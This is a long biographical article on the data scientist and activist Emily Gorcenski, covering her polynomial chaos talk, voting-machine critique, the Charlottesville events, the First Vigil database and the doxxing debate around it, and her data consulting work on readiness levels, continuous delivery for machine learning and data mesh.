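# Emily Gorcenski: career, documentation of far-right violence, and writing on technology

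## Mathematical training and early work in engineering and data ethics

Emily Gorcenski (born 1982) is an American data scientist, activist and writer trained in computational mathematics. She was living in Charlottesville, Virginia, when the white nationalist rally Unite the Right was held there in August 2017. She opposed the rally, moved to Berlin the next year and built First Vigil, a public database of US criminal cases against people with ties to far-right movements. In Germany she led data work at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. Journalists and researchers who follow far-right violence know her for the database, while other readers, mostly in and around the technology industry, know her for essays that treat Silicon Valley's hopes for artificial intelligence as a religious movement.

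Gorcenski entered Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an engineering university in Troy, New York, in 2000. In *Making God*, her long essay on the history of AI, she recalls that hers was one of the first classes required to carry laptops. She began in aeronautical and mechanical engineering and left with a degree in mathematics. She calls the subject computational mathematics, the branch concerned with turning equations into calculations a computer can carry out. She says she began working with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of weights, in 2008, four years before their success at recognising images made them popular. She remembers them as niche tools for specific technical problems.

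Little is recorded about her working life before 2018, and most of it comes from conference biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves. These list the fields she worked in but don't name her employers from that period. The biography from USENIX, a computing association, lists aeronautical engineering, plasma physics and biotechnology. Infoshare's *Emily Gorcenski*, from a Polish technology conference, lists biomedical device software and uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its results. According to GOTO's *Emily Gorcenski*, she has more than ten years of experience in scientific computing and engineering research. The first employer named in such biographies is Thoughtworks, where O’Reilly's *Emily Gorcenski* (2019) lists her as lead data scientist.

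*About Me*, on Gorcenski's own site, is a little more specific, mentioning video games for therapy and rehabilitation and the detection of failing sensors in active control systems. (A control system such as an autopilot corrects itself using sensor readings, so a sensor that fails undetected makes it correct for something that isn't happening.) She also says she was technical principal investigator, responsible for the technical side of a project, on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, but she names neither the grant nor the years. Legacy Code Rocks (2017), a software podcast, provides some outside support for her aerospace work. It introduced her as an expert on aerospace software, and its hosts had first approached her to talk about estimating and budgeting for government projects.

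### Polynomial chaos

Gorcenski's 2017 talk at PyData Berlin, a conference for people who analyse data in Python, gives the clearest view of her as a mathematician. It covered a method that, according to the abstract of her *Polynomial Chaos*, few people know outside some engineering fields.

An engineer may want to simulate how a wing vibrates but know its stiffness only roughly. The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the simulation thousands of times, each with a randomly drawn stiffness, to see how much the results vary. This works badly if each run takes an afternoon rather than a millisecond.

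Polynomial chaos replaces most of the runs with algebra. The mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced it shortly before the Second World War, according to Hearn's *Polynomial Chaos*, a set of notes that closely follows Gorcenski's talk. The "chaos" in the name does not have its modern meaning. The method represents an uncertain quantity as a weighted sum of polynomials in a simple random variable, z. The polynomials have to be orthogonal, which means that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all the values z can take. If z follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the right family is the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1.

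Every polynomial after the first averages to zero, so the first coefficient is the mean of the whole sum. Because the cross-products also average to zero, the variance is the sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients, each multiplied by the average square of its polynomial. That average square is 1 for z and 2 for z² − 1.

Take a quantity X that is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and let Y = X². Then X = 10 + z, and squaring gives 100 + 20z + z². Regroup this in Hermite polynomials:

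Y = 101 + 20z + (z² − 1)

The mean of Y is 101. The variance is 20² × 1 + 1² × 2 = 402. Nobody has drawn a random number.

The algebra was easy here because the formula for Y was known. In a real simulation it is not, but the engineer can recover the coefficients from a few well-chosen runs. If a slow program did the squaring, runs at X = 9, 10 and 11 would return 81, 100 and 121. Only one quadratic passes through those three points, and its coefficients are again 101, 20 and 1. Random sampling would be far slower. Its typical error in the mean after N runs is about 20/√N, so 10,000 runs would still leave an error of around 0.2. The method does unusually well in this example because Y is exactly a quadratic, but the general procedure is the same. *Polynomial chaos expansions*, part of the manual for the Python package Uncertainpy, describes a default procedure that evaluates the model at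 a set of points and fits the coefficients by regression.

The saving in simulation runs shrinks as the number of uncertain inputs grows. With d inputs and polynomials up to total degree p, the sum has (d + p)!/(d! p!) terms. At degree three that is 4 terms for one input, 56 for five, 1,771 for twenty and 23,426 for fifty, and an ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are terms. Limiting the total degree already reduces the number of terms. Lecture slides on Speaker Deck compare this with keeping every product of the one-variable polynomials, which for twenty inputs at degree three would mean about a trillion terms. The error of plain random sampling, by contrast, shrinks at the same rate however many inputs there are. The Uncertainpy manual gives a practical limit of about twenty inputs. Gorcenski promises "far fewer simulation runs" in the abstract but does not mention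 this limit.

The method also has smaller restrictions. The quantity must have a finite variance, a condition Gorcenski does state. A model with sudden jumps in its output needs many terms, because polynomials are smooth. The mean and variance can be read from the coefficients, but to get percentiles the user has to draw samples from the fitted polynomial, which takes almost no computation.

Much of the talk covered a second use, describing an awkward distribution in terms of a familiar one by matching them percentile by percentile. For example, the median of an exponential distribution with mean 1 is about 0.69 and the median of a standard normal is 0, so the polynomial should turn 0 into something close to 0.69. To find each coefficient, one multiplies the exponential value at each percentile by the Hermite polynomial of the matching normal value, averages over all percentiles, and divides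 by the average of that polynomial's square. Hearn used 21 terms and 5,000 normal draws to approximate the exponential distribution. Gorcenski gave the talk again at Infoshare in October 2022, and the abstract of Gorcenski (2022), *Polynomial Chaos*, added a new application, generating synthetic data to test data pipelines or assess machine learning models.

### Voting machines and connected devices

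Software for aircraft and medical devices faces outside scrutiny that most software does not. In 2016, Gorcenski began publicly asking why other programs with serious consequences did not face the same scrutiny.

Gorcenski's work on voting machines reached the widest audience. After the November election, she compared the machines with medical devices on Twitter, and readers pointed her to the federal certification scheme, she told Bond in *Electronic voting machines are broken*, a Daily Dot interview. She then went through the public test reports. Her GitHub repository, *voting-machines*, summarises how laboratories had reviewed the software of 31 certified versions of voting systems from five manufacturers. Most entries describe a check against a style guide or a comparison with the previous version. She pointed out that style covers matters such as line length and indentation, and does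 not affect what a program does.

She illustrated the danger with an invented fragment of code. It adds one vote for a candidate named Smith each time someone votes for Smith, but once the machine has recorded more than 1,000 votes, it adds two. The code is tidy, so it passes an automated style check. It also passes a trial with 100 ballots.

Her summary that certification "effectively only looks at code style" slightly overstates what her table shows. One laboratory had read 3% of a system's code, focusing on the functions that handle vote data, and another had verified the "integrity" of two systems. Certification also included functional tests, as she acknowledges. But none of this would reliably catch a fault designed to stay hidden during testing, which was her main point. The Daily Dot claimed more, offering "the code to prove it" in its headline. The repository holds test reports and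 a made-up example, but no source code from a real machine and no evidence that anyone had changed a vote.

She proposed fairly conventional engineering remedies: paper copies of ballots, random audits, an analysis of every path through the code that touches a vote, and a security review with an expiry date. She also wanted a cheaper way to approve small changes, because manufacturers were leaving known bugs in place to avoid the cost of recertification. She argued for civil and criminal penalties for companies that knowingly leave vulnerabilities unfixed, modeled on the rules for medical devices. By her count, 16 states had no testing or certification requirement at all. She doubted that the federal government could simply impose one, because the states run elections.

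After a leaked National Security Agency report described Russian attempts to break into election contractors' systems, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Gorcenski's evaluation to argue for open code and routine audits in its post *Transparency Is Solution to Shameful Lack of Security For US Voting Systems*. The post gives the number of states without requirements as 20, while her table has 16. The ACLU also noted that the software in the leak handled voter registration, which the certification material she had collected barely covered.

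In *The Coming Ethics of the Internet of Things*, Gorcenski (2016) made a broader version of the argument about the "internet of things", household and personal devices with sensors and a network connection. She began with Robert Moses, the New York planner who, in the account she follows, kept Black and Jewish residents away from Long Island's beaches by building parkway bridges too low for buses. Such bridges remain in place even when laws change. She thought connected devices were becoming similar infrastructure, with their makers' assumptions built in.

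Her best material is about accuracy and liability. In 2015, Pennsylvania police used data from a woman's fitness tracker to dispute her report of a rape and charged her with false reporting. A prosecutor said the device had "sealed the deal". Yet US regulators classed it as a "general wellness device", whose maker did not have to prove that it worked. Gorcenski cited research that found consumer trackers' measurements of energy use were off by an average of 15 to 30%, and her own demonstration that a tracker could report a heart rate for a raw chicken breast. This evidence shows that a court would need some other reason to believe the data in the Pennsylvania case, though not that the data were wrong.

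Another example was a Samsung refrigerator that photographed its contents whenever the door closed. If the owner kept medicine in it, the refrigerator was uploading health information, and US medical privacy law did not apply because Samsung was neither a care provider nor an insurer. If the information reached the owner's employer, it was unclear who would be liable. Gorcenski still thought cheap sensors could greatly help people with disabilities, and she accepted that Tesla's Autopilot had a lower death rate per mile than ordinary driving, though she attacked the company for calling a fatal crash a "statistical inevitability".

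In 2017 she spoke on the subject at JSConf EU, a conference for programmers who use JavaScript, the main language of web pages. According to the outline in Class Central's *The Ethics of the Internet of Things*, she asked whether the language was fit to control things that can hurt people. One of her examples was LeftPad, a tiny shared package whose removal in 2016 broke many programs that depended on it. She also drew on medical, automotive and aerospace engineering, in effect inviting web developers to adopt the practices of her previous fields. It is hard to identify any rule or product that changed as a result, and in *Making God* she writes that she has mostly retired from this kind of work.

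### OkCupid and LambdaConf

Two other disputes of 2016 had less to do with whether technology worked than with how technical people treated everyone else.

In May of that year, Emil Kirkegaard, a master's student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and a colleague published data on almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had collected it with scraping software. Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles* records that they had asked neither the site nor its users. The files held usernames, ages, locations, sexual interests and answers to thousands of personal questions, according to Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*. When asked whether the researchers had tried to anonymise the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public."

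Gorcenski criticised the ethics of the release at the time, and in 2017 she discussed the case with the journalist Sarah Jeong at the Mozilla Festival, in a session on fake news and fake science. Kirkegaard's defence has some merit, since people had put these answers on a website for strangers to read. But a file of 70,000 profiles can be searched, sorted and matched against the same usernames elsewhere, while someone who reads a single profile learns about only one person. Fortune (2016) reported that Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it would be easy to identify more than 10,000 of the people and connect them to their sexual preferences.

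The Open Science Framework, which hosted the data, did remove it, but for a different reason, after OkCupid filed a copyright claim, according to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016). Kirkegaard had submitted the accompanying paper to a journal he edited himself, and he said its fate was being discussed internally. Markham, who taught at Kirkegaard's university, pointed out in *OKCupid data release fiasco* that many people had already downloaded the files and were passing them on.

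The quarrel over LambdaConf, a conference in Boulder, Colorado, had begun earlier that spring. The conference was for functional programming, a style of writing software that favours abstraction and mathematical purity, and it had invited Curtis Yarvin to speak about Urbit, his computing platform. Under the name Mencius Moldbug, Yarvin had written the blog that founded neoreaction, a small movement that wanted a return to monarchy and rule by a genetic elite. The Daily Dot reported that critics called several of his posts racist and pro-slavery. The organisers did not withdraw the invitation.

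Some held that a programming conference should judge a talk on its technical content, while others held that a conference claiming to welcome everyone could not give a platform to a man who had argued in print that some of those people were inferior. A LambdaConf speaker who wrote on GitHub as vmarquez (2016) opposed excluding anyone for their beliefs, but had concluded that Yarvin was being disingenuous when he claimed to have left Moldbug behind. If vmarquez was right, it was doubtful that the engineer could be separated from the blogger, as the case for inviting him largely assumed.

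Gorcenski was among Yarvin's opponents. In *Making God* she writes that she was first struck more by his standing as a technologist than by the toxicity of his politics. She also describes how far-right figures, including Milo Yiannopoulos and Vox Day, used the affair to portray the objectors as enemies of progress. Her name appeared on a list of "social justice warriors". Writing years later, after Charlottesville, she calls her opposition "one of my first acts of public antifascism".

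## Charlottesville and the First Vigil database

The OkCupid and LambdaConf disputes convinced Gorcenski that the far right used social media much better than the left did. Gorcenski (2021) recalls in *Solace and Solitude* that when white nationalists announced rallies in Charlottesville for the summer of 2017, she decided to use her verified Twitter account to draw their anger away from less visible local activists. She also built relationships with journalists. According to The Root's *Neo-Nazi Who Went by ‘Tyrone’ Doxxed Out of Marines*, she tried and failed to persuade the city council to revoke the permit for Unite the Right. Z95.1's *A critic of Unite the Right, Emily Gorcenski, is leaving town* reports that Michael Signer, the mayor at the time, later apologised to her.

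On the night of 11 August, several hundred white nationalists carried torches through the grounds of the University of Virginia, and Gorcenski livestreamed the march. At a statue of Thomas Jefferson, the marchers surrounded about 40 counter-protesters, including her. Christopher Cantwell, a far-right radio host from New Hampshire who was due to speak at the rally, used pepper spray there. In a separate incident on 8 July, a white supremacist had pepper-sprayed her at a Ku Klux Klan rally, according to Charlottesville Tomorrow (2022). On 12 August, a white supremacist drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring dozens of others.

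Gorcenski and another counter-protester, Kristopher Goad, pressed charges against Cantwell. Cantwell faced two felony charges but pleaded guilty on 20 July 2018 to two misdemeanour counts of assault and battery, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *And stay out* (2018). He had already spent 107 days in jail and did not have to serve any more. The court gave him eight hours to leave Virginia, banned him from the state for five years and forbade him to contact either victim. He also had to pay $250 for identifying them in his broadcasts while on bond. Reports differ on the suspended part of the sentence. C-VILLE Weekly gives the total as two years, while ThinkProgress quotes a Washington Post report of two concurrent 12-month terms with all but seven months suspended.

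The prosecutor, Robert Tracci, told the judge that video would have shown Cantwell pepper-spraying another man, and that the spray drifted onto Gorcenski and Goad. Profiles of Gorcenski usually say, less exactly, that Cantwell pepper-sprayed her. Gorcenski and Goad supported the plea agreement. Cantwell told the Associated Press (2018) that he still considered the spraying self-defence.

Cantwell had also sued the two of them in federal court, claiming they were trying to frame him, and they had countersued. The court refused his lawyer's requests to use male pronouns and a former name for Gorcenski, who is a transgender woman. The parties settled both suits in 2018 by releasing their claims against each other, so no court ruled on whose account was right.

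Another criminal case that collapsed concerned the publication of Gorcenski's address online. In October 2017, a false report sent police to her home, a form of harassment known as swatting. Police arrested Jason Kessler, the organiser of Unite the Right, over the post. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 18 January 2018, after new evidence showed that he did not control the account that posted the address. Gorcenski had brought them the information herself, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Kessler harassment charge dropped*.

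She moved to Berlin later that year. Tracci said that harassment connected with the Cantwell case was part of the reason. She continued to receive threats there. In 2019 she asked the FBI for its files on her, and the bureau estimated that it held 12,051 pages. About 18 months later it sent her a handful. She published them in *My FBI Records from Charlottesville and Beyond*, with her identifying details removed. They cover a false anonymous tip against her before the rally, a threatening letter, and a threat against her in Germany from Atomwaffen Division, an armed neo-Nazi group. She returned to Charlottesville in 2025 after seven years abroad, as she explains in Charlottesville Tomorrow's *She’s been around the world over the last year but came back*.

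### Two marines

In May 2018, the news organisation ProPublica and the documentary series Frontline published private chats in which Vasillios Pistolis, a US Marine Corps lance corporal linked to Atomwaffen, boasted about violence in Charlottesville. He wrote that he had "drop kicked" Gorcenski at the torch march and referred to her with a slur for transgender people, according to the report as reprinted by FlaglerLive. Gorcenski identified Pistolis as the man who had kicked her and confirmed that the chats described the attack accurately, according to the same report as reprinted by The National Memo.

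Ed Beck, a former marine who had served in the same logistics unit as Pistolis, had identified him as a threat before Gorcenski did. Beck had compiled a dossier from Pistolis's social media accounts and footage of the rally. He telephoned military police on 29 October 2017 and offered it to them, according to ProPublica's *An Alarming Tip About a Neo-Nazi Marine, Then an Uncertain Response* (2018). He said they did not take it. Gorcenski, as a victim, confirmed what the chats and pictures already suggested. Pistolis denied having been in Charlottesville.

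In June 2018 a summary court martial, which ProPublica compares to a misdemeanour trial, convicted Pistolis of disobeying orders and making false statements. He was not convicted of assaulting Gorcenski or anyone else. His sentence was 28 days' confinement, demotion to the lowest rank and the loss of two-thirds of a month's pay, according to *Marine with alleged neo-Nazi connections booted from the Marine Corps* (Snow, 2018). The Corps removed him on 11 July.

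Gorcenski identified another marine, Michael Chesny, herself. After the rally, the media collective Unicorn Riot published leaked logs from Discord, the chat service the organisers had used. Gorcenski searched them and found threats against her life. She worked out that a user called "Tyrone" was Chesny, an explosives specialist at an airbase in North Carolina. One clue was a photograph he had posted, and she said the identification took her about an hour and a half. The Root's headline credits this exposure with ending his career. But local police had arrested him in 2017 after he and another marine hung a banner with a white power slogan from a building, so the Corps may have had enough reason to remove him without her work.

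### How First Vigil worked

While her own case went through the courts, Gorcenski tried to follow the other cases from the rally and found them hard to track. First Vigil, which she built with other activists and launched in late October 2018, put them in one place. The database covered state and federal criminal cases. Three weeks after the launch, it held 75 cases against 54 defendants, the earliest from the beginning of 2017, according to ABA Journal's *New database tracks the prosecution of right-wing extremists* (2018).

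The site's definition of far-right violence included incidents that "are or can be connected to" hate crimes, terrorism, reactionary extremism and white supremacy, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Data Scientist Creates System for Tracking White Supremacist Activity* (2020). The phrase "can be" left much to the judgement of whoever added a case. Gorcenski said that every case involved an event that reputable news organisations had covered.

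Each entry listed the defendants and charges, linked to court documents and gave the date and place of the next hearing, according to Vice's *The Data Scientist Tracking America's White Supremacists*. The hearing dates mattered because testimony often includes information missing from the case file. Observers took notes in court and sent them to Gorcenski. She had difficulty fitting federal, state and local records into a common format, and because she was not a lawyer, she asked lawyers to help with the legal context.

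Gorcenski or a colleague had to notice changes in a case, such as a dropped or reduced charge, and enter them by hand, which she acknowledged could take time. A notice near the top of the site stated that everyone on the list was innocent until proven guilty and that an arrest, charge or indictment was not evidence of wrongdoing. It also stated that the list was not an endorsement of the police.

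A shooting in Gainesville, Florida, after a speaking event by the white nationalist Richard Spencer, shows what Gorcenski hoped to get from the documents. Police arrested three men and the press wrote about those three, but four people had been in the Jeep. Gorcenski found the original arrest report, which named the fourth. That person had given the police a false address, which she traced to a fifth person, a well-known neo-Nazi from the Houston area. He had not been in the Jeep, but he had been in Gainesville that day.

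A list of defendants alone would have left out both of them. The address was good evidence that the fourth and fifth people were connected, and a reasonable lead for a reporter, but it was not evidence that the fifth person knew about the shooting or took part in it.

By December 2020 First Vigil covered 399 people, more than 1,900 individual counts and 91 far-right organisations, according to Insight Into Diversity. The number of people had grown about sevenfold in two years. (The 1,900 counts should not be compared with the 75 cases at launch, because one case can contain many counts.)

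Gorcenski appears to have stopped maintaining the database soon afterwards. In March 2021 she announced that she was retiring from activism and would give the data to "an institution of repute", which she did not name. She wrote that more people were now doing this work, and with more skill than she had. Her own site lists two smaller projects from the same period but not First Vigil. She sits on the advisory board of the Prosecution Project, which studies how courts treat extremism and political violence. That project would be a natural place for the data, but it is unclear whether the data went there.

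### What a list of reported cases can show

Heidi Beirich, then director of the Intelligence Project at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that monitors extremists, welcomed the database. She told ABA Journal that no one had collected these prosecutions in one place before. She expected researchers to use it to find out whether far-right defendants were convicted as often and punished as severely as Islamist ones.

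The gap she described was real. Prosecutors often charge extremists with ordinary drug, weapons or violent offences, and the defendant's politics may never come up in the charging documents or at trial, so a keyword search for "domestic terrorism" misses these cases. When Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, jointly requested the docket numbers of 1,441 federal domestic terrorism prosecutions from the previous 16 years, the Justice Department refused to release even those, and they sued. Someone who reads the news, recognises a name and looks up the court file can find cases that have no official terrorism label.

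But this way of finding cases also limits what anyone can conclude from them. A crime reached First Vigil only if somebody reported it, police or prosecutors acted, a news outlet covered it and Gorcenski's team had time to enter it. Many crimes were lost at the first stage alone. A US government survey of victims estimated about 250,000 hate crimes a year between 2004 and 2015, while 88% of the agencies that sent hate crime data to the FBI for 2016 reported none. Most of those crimes would not have belonged in First Vigil, since few people who commit a hate crime are members of an organised movement. The database's growth from 54 people to 399 does not show that violence grew, because much of it must reflect two more years of data entry. Gorcenski herself called the database "non-comprehensive" and said that she could not keep up.

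The First Vigil database also could not show how far-right violence compares with other kinds, because it covered only far-right cases. When Gorcenski argued in 2020 that the far right commits the vast majority of extremist crime, she relied on the Anti-Defamation League, which had attributed 38 of one year's 42 extremist murders to the far right. That figure is strong evidence about murders, which are a small part of extremist crime.

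Gorcenski most wanted the database to challenge the idea that attackers such as Dylann Roof, who murdered Black churchgoers in South Carolina, are "lone wolves". She thought the records would show a well-connected movement whose members met on the same forums and at the same events. They can show that for particular people, as they did in Gainesville. But the database has a similar problem here, because it selects people for their links to the movement and so cannot show how common such links are.

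Beirich's comparison with Islamist defendants would have the same problem. The press is more likely to cover serious cases, which tend to bring longer sentences, so a researcher would need a set of Islamist cases chosen in the same way. With such a set, First Vigil's record of charges and outcomes would be useful for the comparison. It was already useful for simpler questions, such as what happened to the men arrested in Charlottesville.

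### The dispute over naming defendants

Critics called Gorcenski a doxxer, and by August 2020 some were accusing her of harassment and stalking. She answered in *Writing About White Supremacist Terrorism Is Not a Crime* that First Vigil was journalism. Courts in the United States are open, and newspapers there normally name people accused of crimes. The site left out ages and cities of residence unless they helped explain a case, so an entry often contained less information than the news story it was based on.

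Gorcenski's best argument for First Vigil is that it would be fairer to a cleared defendant than his local paper's archive. A newspaper may report an arrest and never mention that prosecutors later dropped the charge, whereas First Vigil was supposed to record both. This only works while somebody keeps the entries up to date. A copy of the site archived in January 2019 still shows every case as it stood then.

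Her other argument was weaker. She told Vice in 2018 that First Vigil could not be a doxing tool because it was "merely covering things that are already in public record", and she compared it to PACER, the federal courts' online records system. But PACER charges for documents and does not sort defendants by ideology. First Vigil made it easy to find several hundred people whom many readers had reason to hate, and Vice pointed out that nobody who publishes a name in such circumstances can control what a mob does with it. Gorcenski had recognised this problem in 2016, when the researcher who released the OkCupid profiles also argued that the data were already public.

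The two cases differ. People on a dating site had not expected strangers to compile their answers, and there was little public interest in knowing those answers. Criminal trials are public so that people can see how the state treats the accused, and the victims and neighbours of a violent movement have good reason to follow the trials. That justifies a list of this kind, but the list can still do harm, and Gorcenski's care in deciding what to leave out suggests that she knew this.

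Gorcenski ran the site from Berlin, so the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could apply to her even though the defendants were American. She cited Article 85, which requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism, and to create exemptions where they are needed. The article does not itself exempt publishers, so her protection depended on German law and on whether a court would accept an activist's database as journalism.

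If it did not, she would have had to deal with Article 10, which allows people to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Article 10 also reserves any comprehensive register of convictions for official control. First Vigil's gaps made it weaker for research, but would have helped her show that it was not a comprehensive register. The exemptions for journalism can extend to Article 10, so whether it restricted her depended on whether she qualified for them. She wrote that nobody had asked her to remove an entry under the "right to be forgotten", and that she would honour such a request.

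That was a considerable change from 2018, when she had told Vice about a larger plan in which people would go to fascist rallies, photograph the participants and upload the pictures, and the site would keep a permanent record of known white nationalists. She described a narrower version to ABA Journal, a gallery showing defendants' ties to extremist groups. She does not mention either version in her 2020 defence.

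The larger plan would have lost most of the protection she claimed for First Vigil. Attending a rally is legal, so there would be no charge to report and no verdict to correct the record. A volunteer might also misidentify someone in a crowd, and a notice about the presumption of innocence does little for someone who hasn't been accused of a crime. There is still a case for identifying some participants, particularly someone like Chesny, a serving marine who had made threats. But when Gorcenski identified him, she was doxing him in the ordinary sense. Because his name did not come from a court file, that has to be defended by the danger he posed.

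A companion site, HowHateSleeps, displayed pictures of the homes and private rooms of violent far-right figures to show how they lived when nobody was watching. According to the site's description, quoted by beSpacific, the images came from public court records "except where otherwise indicated". Although nearly everything on the site may already have been public, a photograph of someone's bedroom is far more intrusive than a hearing date.

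### Statues and political writing

In the summer of 2020, Gorcenski started a less contentious record, When They Came Down. It is a collaborative database of monuments to slave owners, colonisers and Confederates that protesters or officials removed, mostly after the murder of George Floyd. A statue that protesters in Bristol, England, had thrown into the water prompted the project. In an interview quoted by The Hill's *This data scientist and Charlottesville survivor uses her skills to track down*, she argued that removing a statue adds to history. She wanted the site to preserve the names of people such as Zyahna Bryant, who started the petition to remove Charlottesville's statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee.

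She has written repeatedly about Charlottesville in opinion pieces. Days after the rally, when President Trump said there had been "very fine people on both sides", she wrote in the Guardian that his reluctance to criticise neo-Nazis emboldened them. She has also written for the magazine Out about transgender Americans' access to healthcare. For the magazine of Political Research Associates, which studies the political right, she wrote about how violent white supremacist groups clean up their image to gain legitimacy.

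She has criticised Democrats almost as harshly. In Slate in 2019 she faulted Terry McAuliffe, who had been governor of Virginia during the rally, and objected to politicians using the attack to their own advantage. In 2022 she told Charlottesville Tomorrow that liberals "value civility and bipartisanship over justice", and that this was a harder form of oppression to fight than the far right's. In the same article Signer, the former mayor, welcomed the city's new attention to racial justice but thought that activists who shouted down council meetings after the rally were helping to destroy the political centre.

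## Data consulting in Germany and her present role

Gorcenski ran First Vigil alongside her consulting job at Thoughtworks. Her earliest dated post there is lead data scientist, the title O'Reilly listed for a talk on 1 May 2019. According to Infoshare, by October 2022 she led Thoughtworks Germany's data service line, which does data work for clients. She was also one of the firm's practice leaders for data mesh, a way of organising a company's data.

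Her other titles come from undated pages, so their order is uncertain. The company's staff profile lists her as principal data scientist and head of data for Germany, while a conference speaker page gives the second title as head of data and AI. Thoughtworks' recruitment page, *Data careers*, lists her as head of data for Europe.

### Readiness levels and the life of a model

Web developers usually expect to release working features every few days or weeks. Data scientists often can't promise that, because at the start nobody knows whether the data contain the pattern the client hopes to use. In her 2018 PyData Berlin talk, *Going Full Stack with Data Science*, Gorcenski proposed borrowing technology readiness levels, which NASA developed in the 1970s to describe how close a new technology is to practical use. On the current nine-step scale, level 1 is basic research and level 9 is a system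 proven in operation.

A hypothetical clothing retailer, for example, wants to predict which orders its customers will return. At the lowest levels, its data scientists look through old orders for anything that predicts a return, such as a customer buying the same coat in two sizes. At this point they can only report whether returns are predictable, and they may find that they aren't. At higher levels, they test a model on orders that weren't used to train it, then run it alongside the live shop without letting it affect the shop. They release a feature only at the top level. A manager who knows the project is at level 2 can ask what it would take to reach level 3, which is more useful than asking for a launch date.

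Gorcenski thought web companies had neglected the scale because most of their projects start well above basic research. She also wanted managers to use it for staffing, since a person who is good at exploring data may be less good at turning a model into a product. She thought data scientists should work with designers, testers and customer relations staff at every stage instead of advising them from a distance. She was fairly modest about the scale, writing that it "may offer some insight" into setting expectations. It measures how mature the work is, so a model can reach level 9 without saving money.

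A model can also get worse again, even if nobody changes the code. If the retailer starts charging for returns, its customers will behave differently and the predictions will become less accurate. In *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning*, Sato and Wider (2019) name three things that can change in such a system: the code, the model and the data. Both were colleagues of Gorcenski's at Thoughtworks.

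At Strata, a data conference in London, Wider and Gorcenski (2019) discussed how to manage these changes. They started from continuous delivery, a set of practices that let software teams release updates within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They argued that data scientists could not adopt it unchanged because data scientists work on whole sets of hypotheses at once, while software engineers work more linearly even when they compare alternatives. They called their version "continuous intelligence". At the retailer, this might mean recording which data and code produced each model, retraining regularly on recent orders, and releasing a new version only if it performs better than the old one in a test. According to GOTO, Gorcenski also taught the subject in a day-long masterclass with Em Grasmeder.

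In a later interview, Gorcenski described a limit of retraining. When the coronavirus pandemic began, shoppers changed their habits overnight, and nothing in the existing data could have prepared supply chain software for it. Logistics companies had planned for hurricanes and earthquakes but not for a shock everywhere at once. An automatic pipeline cannot learn the new behaviour until enough of it has happened, so until then somebody has to notice that the model is wrong and overrule it.

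### Milk, not gold

That interview was *The Realities of Working in Data with Emily Gorcenski*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, recorded soon after ChatGPT appeared. The host, Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their cloud computing bills, asked how true the sales pitch was that data is the new gold. Gorcenski said milk was a better comparison, because data goes bad if nobody uses it in time. Data is cheap to keep but expensive to process, so a company that stores everything in the hope of finding insights later has mostly put off the cost. She thought a company should know before it starts what it is looking for and exactly what it will get from the answer.

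The last part is hard to reconcile with her 2018 talk, which defended looking through data to see what patterns emerge, unless a company sets aside time for exploration and accepts that it may find nothing. Data also loses its value at different speeds. Quinn recalled colleagues who would not let him delete 15-year-old server logs that consisted almost entirely of automatic health checks. Those logs were worthless, but a retailer predicting demand for winter coats needs several years of sales data. Storage cost is also a weaker reason to delete data than it used to be. By Quinn's figures, Amazon's cheapest archive held a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for about $1,000 a month. He said that European data protection law had since given companies better reasons to clear out old records.

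Gorcenski's other main claim was that most organisations do not have the problems of the largest ones. She said companies like to believe they have "big data" because it makes them feel serious, so they buy tools that handle ordinary questions badly. For example, systems built around continuous streams of events suit software developers and live analytics, but make it surprisingly hard to find out how many customers the company had yesterday. She also said that a company building software to read Cambodian driving licences would have less data than Amazon's marketplace generates in a day, even with every licence from the past ten years, but the problem would still be worth solving. Similarly, she argued that most companies had no need to build their own ChatGPT, though they might find a use for someone else's.

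She based this judgement on the clients she had seen as a consultant and offered no survey to support it. Companies that hire consultants may be more likely than others to have bought the wrong tools. But Quinn's basic test is easy to apply. If data fits in a computer's working memory, it is not a big data problem, and by that standard many business questions are small.

Gorcenski argued that the same tools keep people out of data careers. A beginner can learn to build a web application on a laptop for free, but Google's BigQuery and Amazon's Redshift, two services for analysing large datasets, run only in the provider's cloud. She called a surprise bill of $150 "a rite of passage". A single click can start a cluster of machines with storage, monitoring and a network, costing €100 or €200 a day, and it can be hard to find all the parts to switch them off.

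This is a fair complaint about the products that employers list in job advertisements. But if most data problems are small, as she says, a beginner can learn most of the skills, including statistics, Python and the query language SQL, on an ordinary laptop. The attitude she recommends on the Thoughtworks recruitment page may be harder to practise at home: "Data should challenge our assumptions and instincts from time to time."

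### How data mesh works

Data mesh is meant for large, complicated organisations, regardless of how large or complicated their data are. Zhamak Dehghani introduced it in May 2019, while she was at Thoughtworks. She had seen clients spend heavily on data and get little back, and she blamed an arrangement nearly all of them shared. A central team collected data from every part of the business, processed it in a long series of steps and delivered reports. Each handover added delay and another place for things to break.

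Suppose the invented retailer's returns team records why each item came back, and the central team copies those records every night. Then the returns team replaces the reason "wrong size" with "too big" and "too small". The central team's program does not recognise the new reasons and drops those rows, and for weeks nobody connects this with the odd figures in the sales forecast.

Dehghani's first principle is that each business area owns its data. The returns team, for example, becomes responsible for the data about returns, because it knows what the records mean and when they are about to change.

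The second principle, data as a product, requires the team to publish its data in a form that others can rely on. At the retailer, this could be a table with one row for each returned item, giving the date, the reason, the refund and whether the shop can resell the item. The table would come with a description, a named owner and a promise of an update every morning. If customers return 300 of 1,000 coats and 240 are fit to resell, the forecasting department can order 240 fewer coats, and finance records 300 refunds and the loss of 60 coats. Their figures agree because both departments use the same table.

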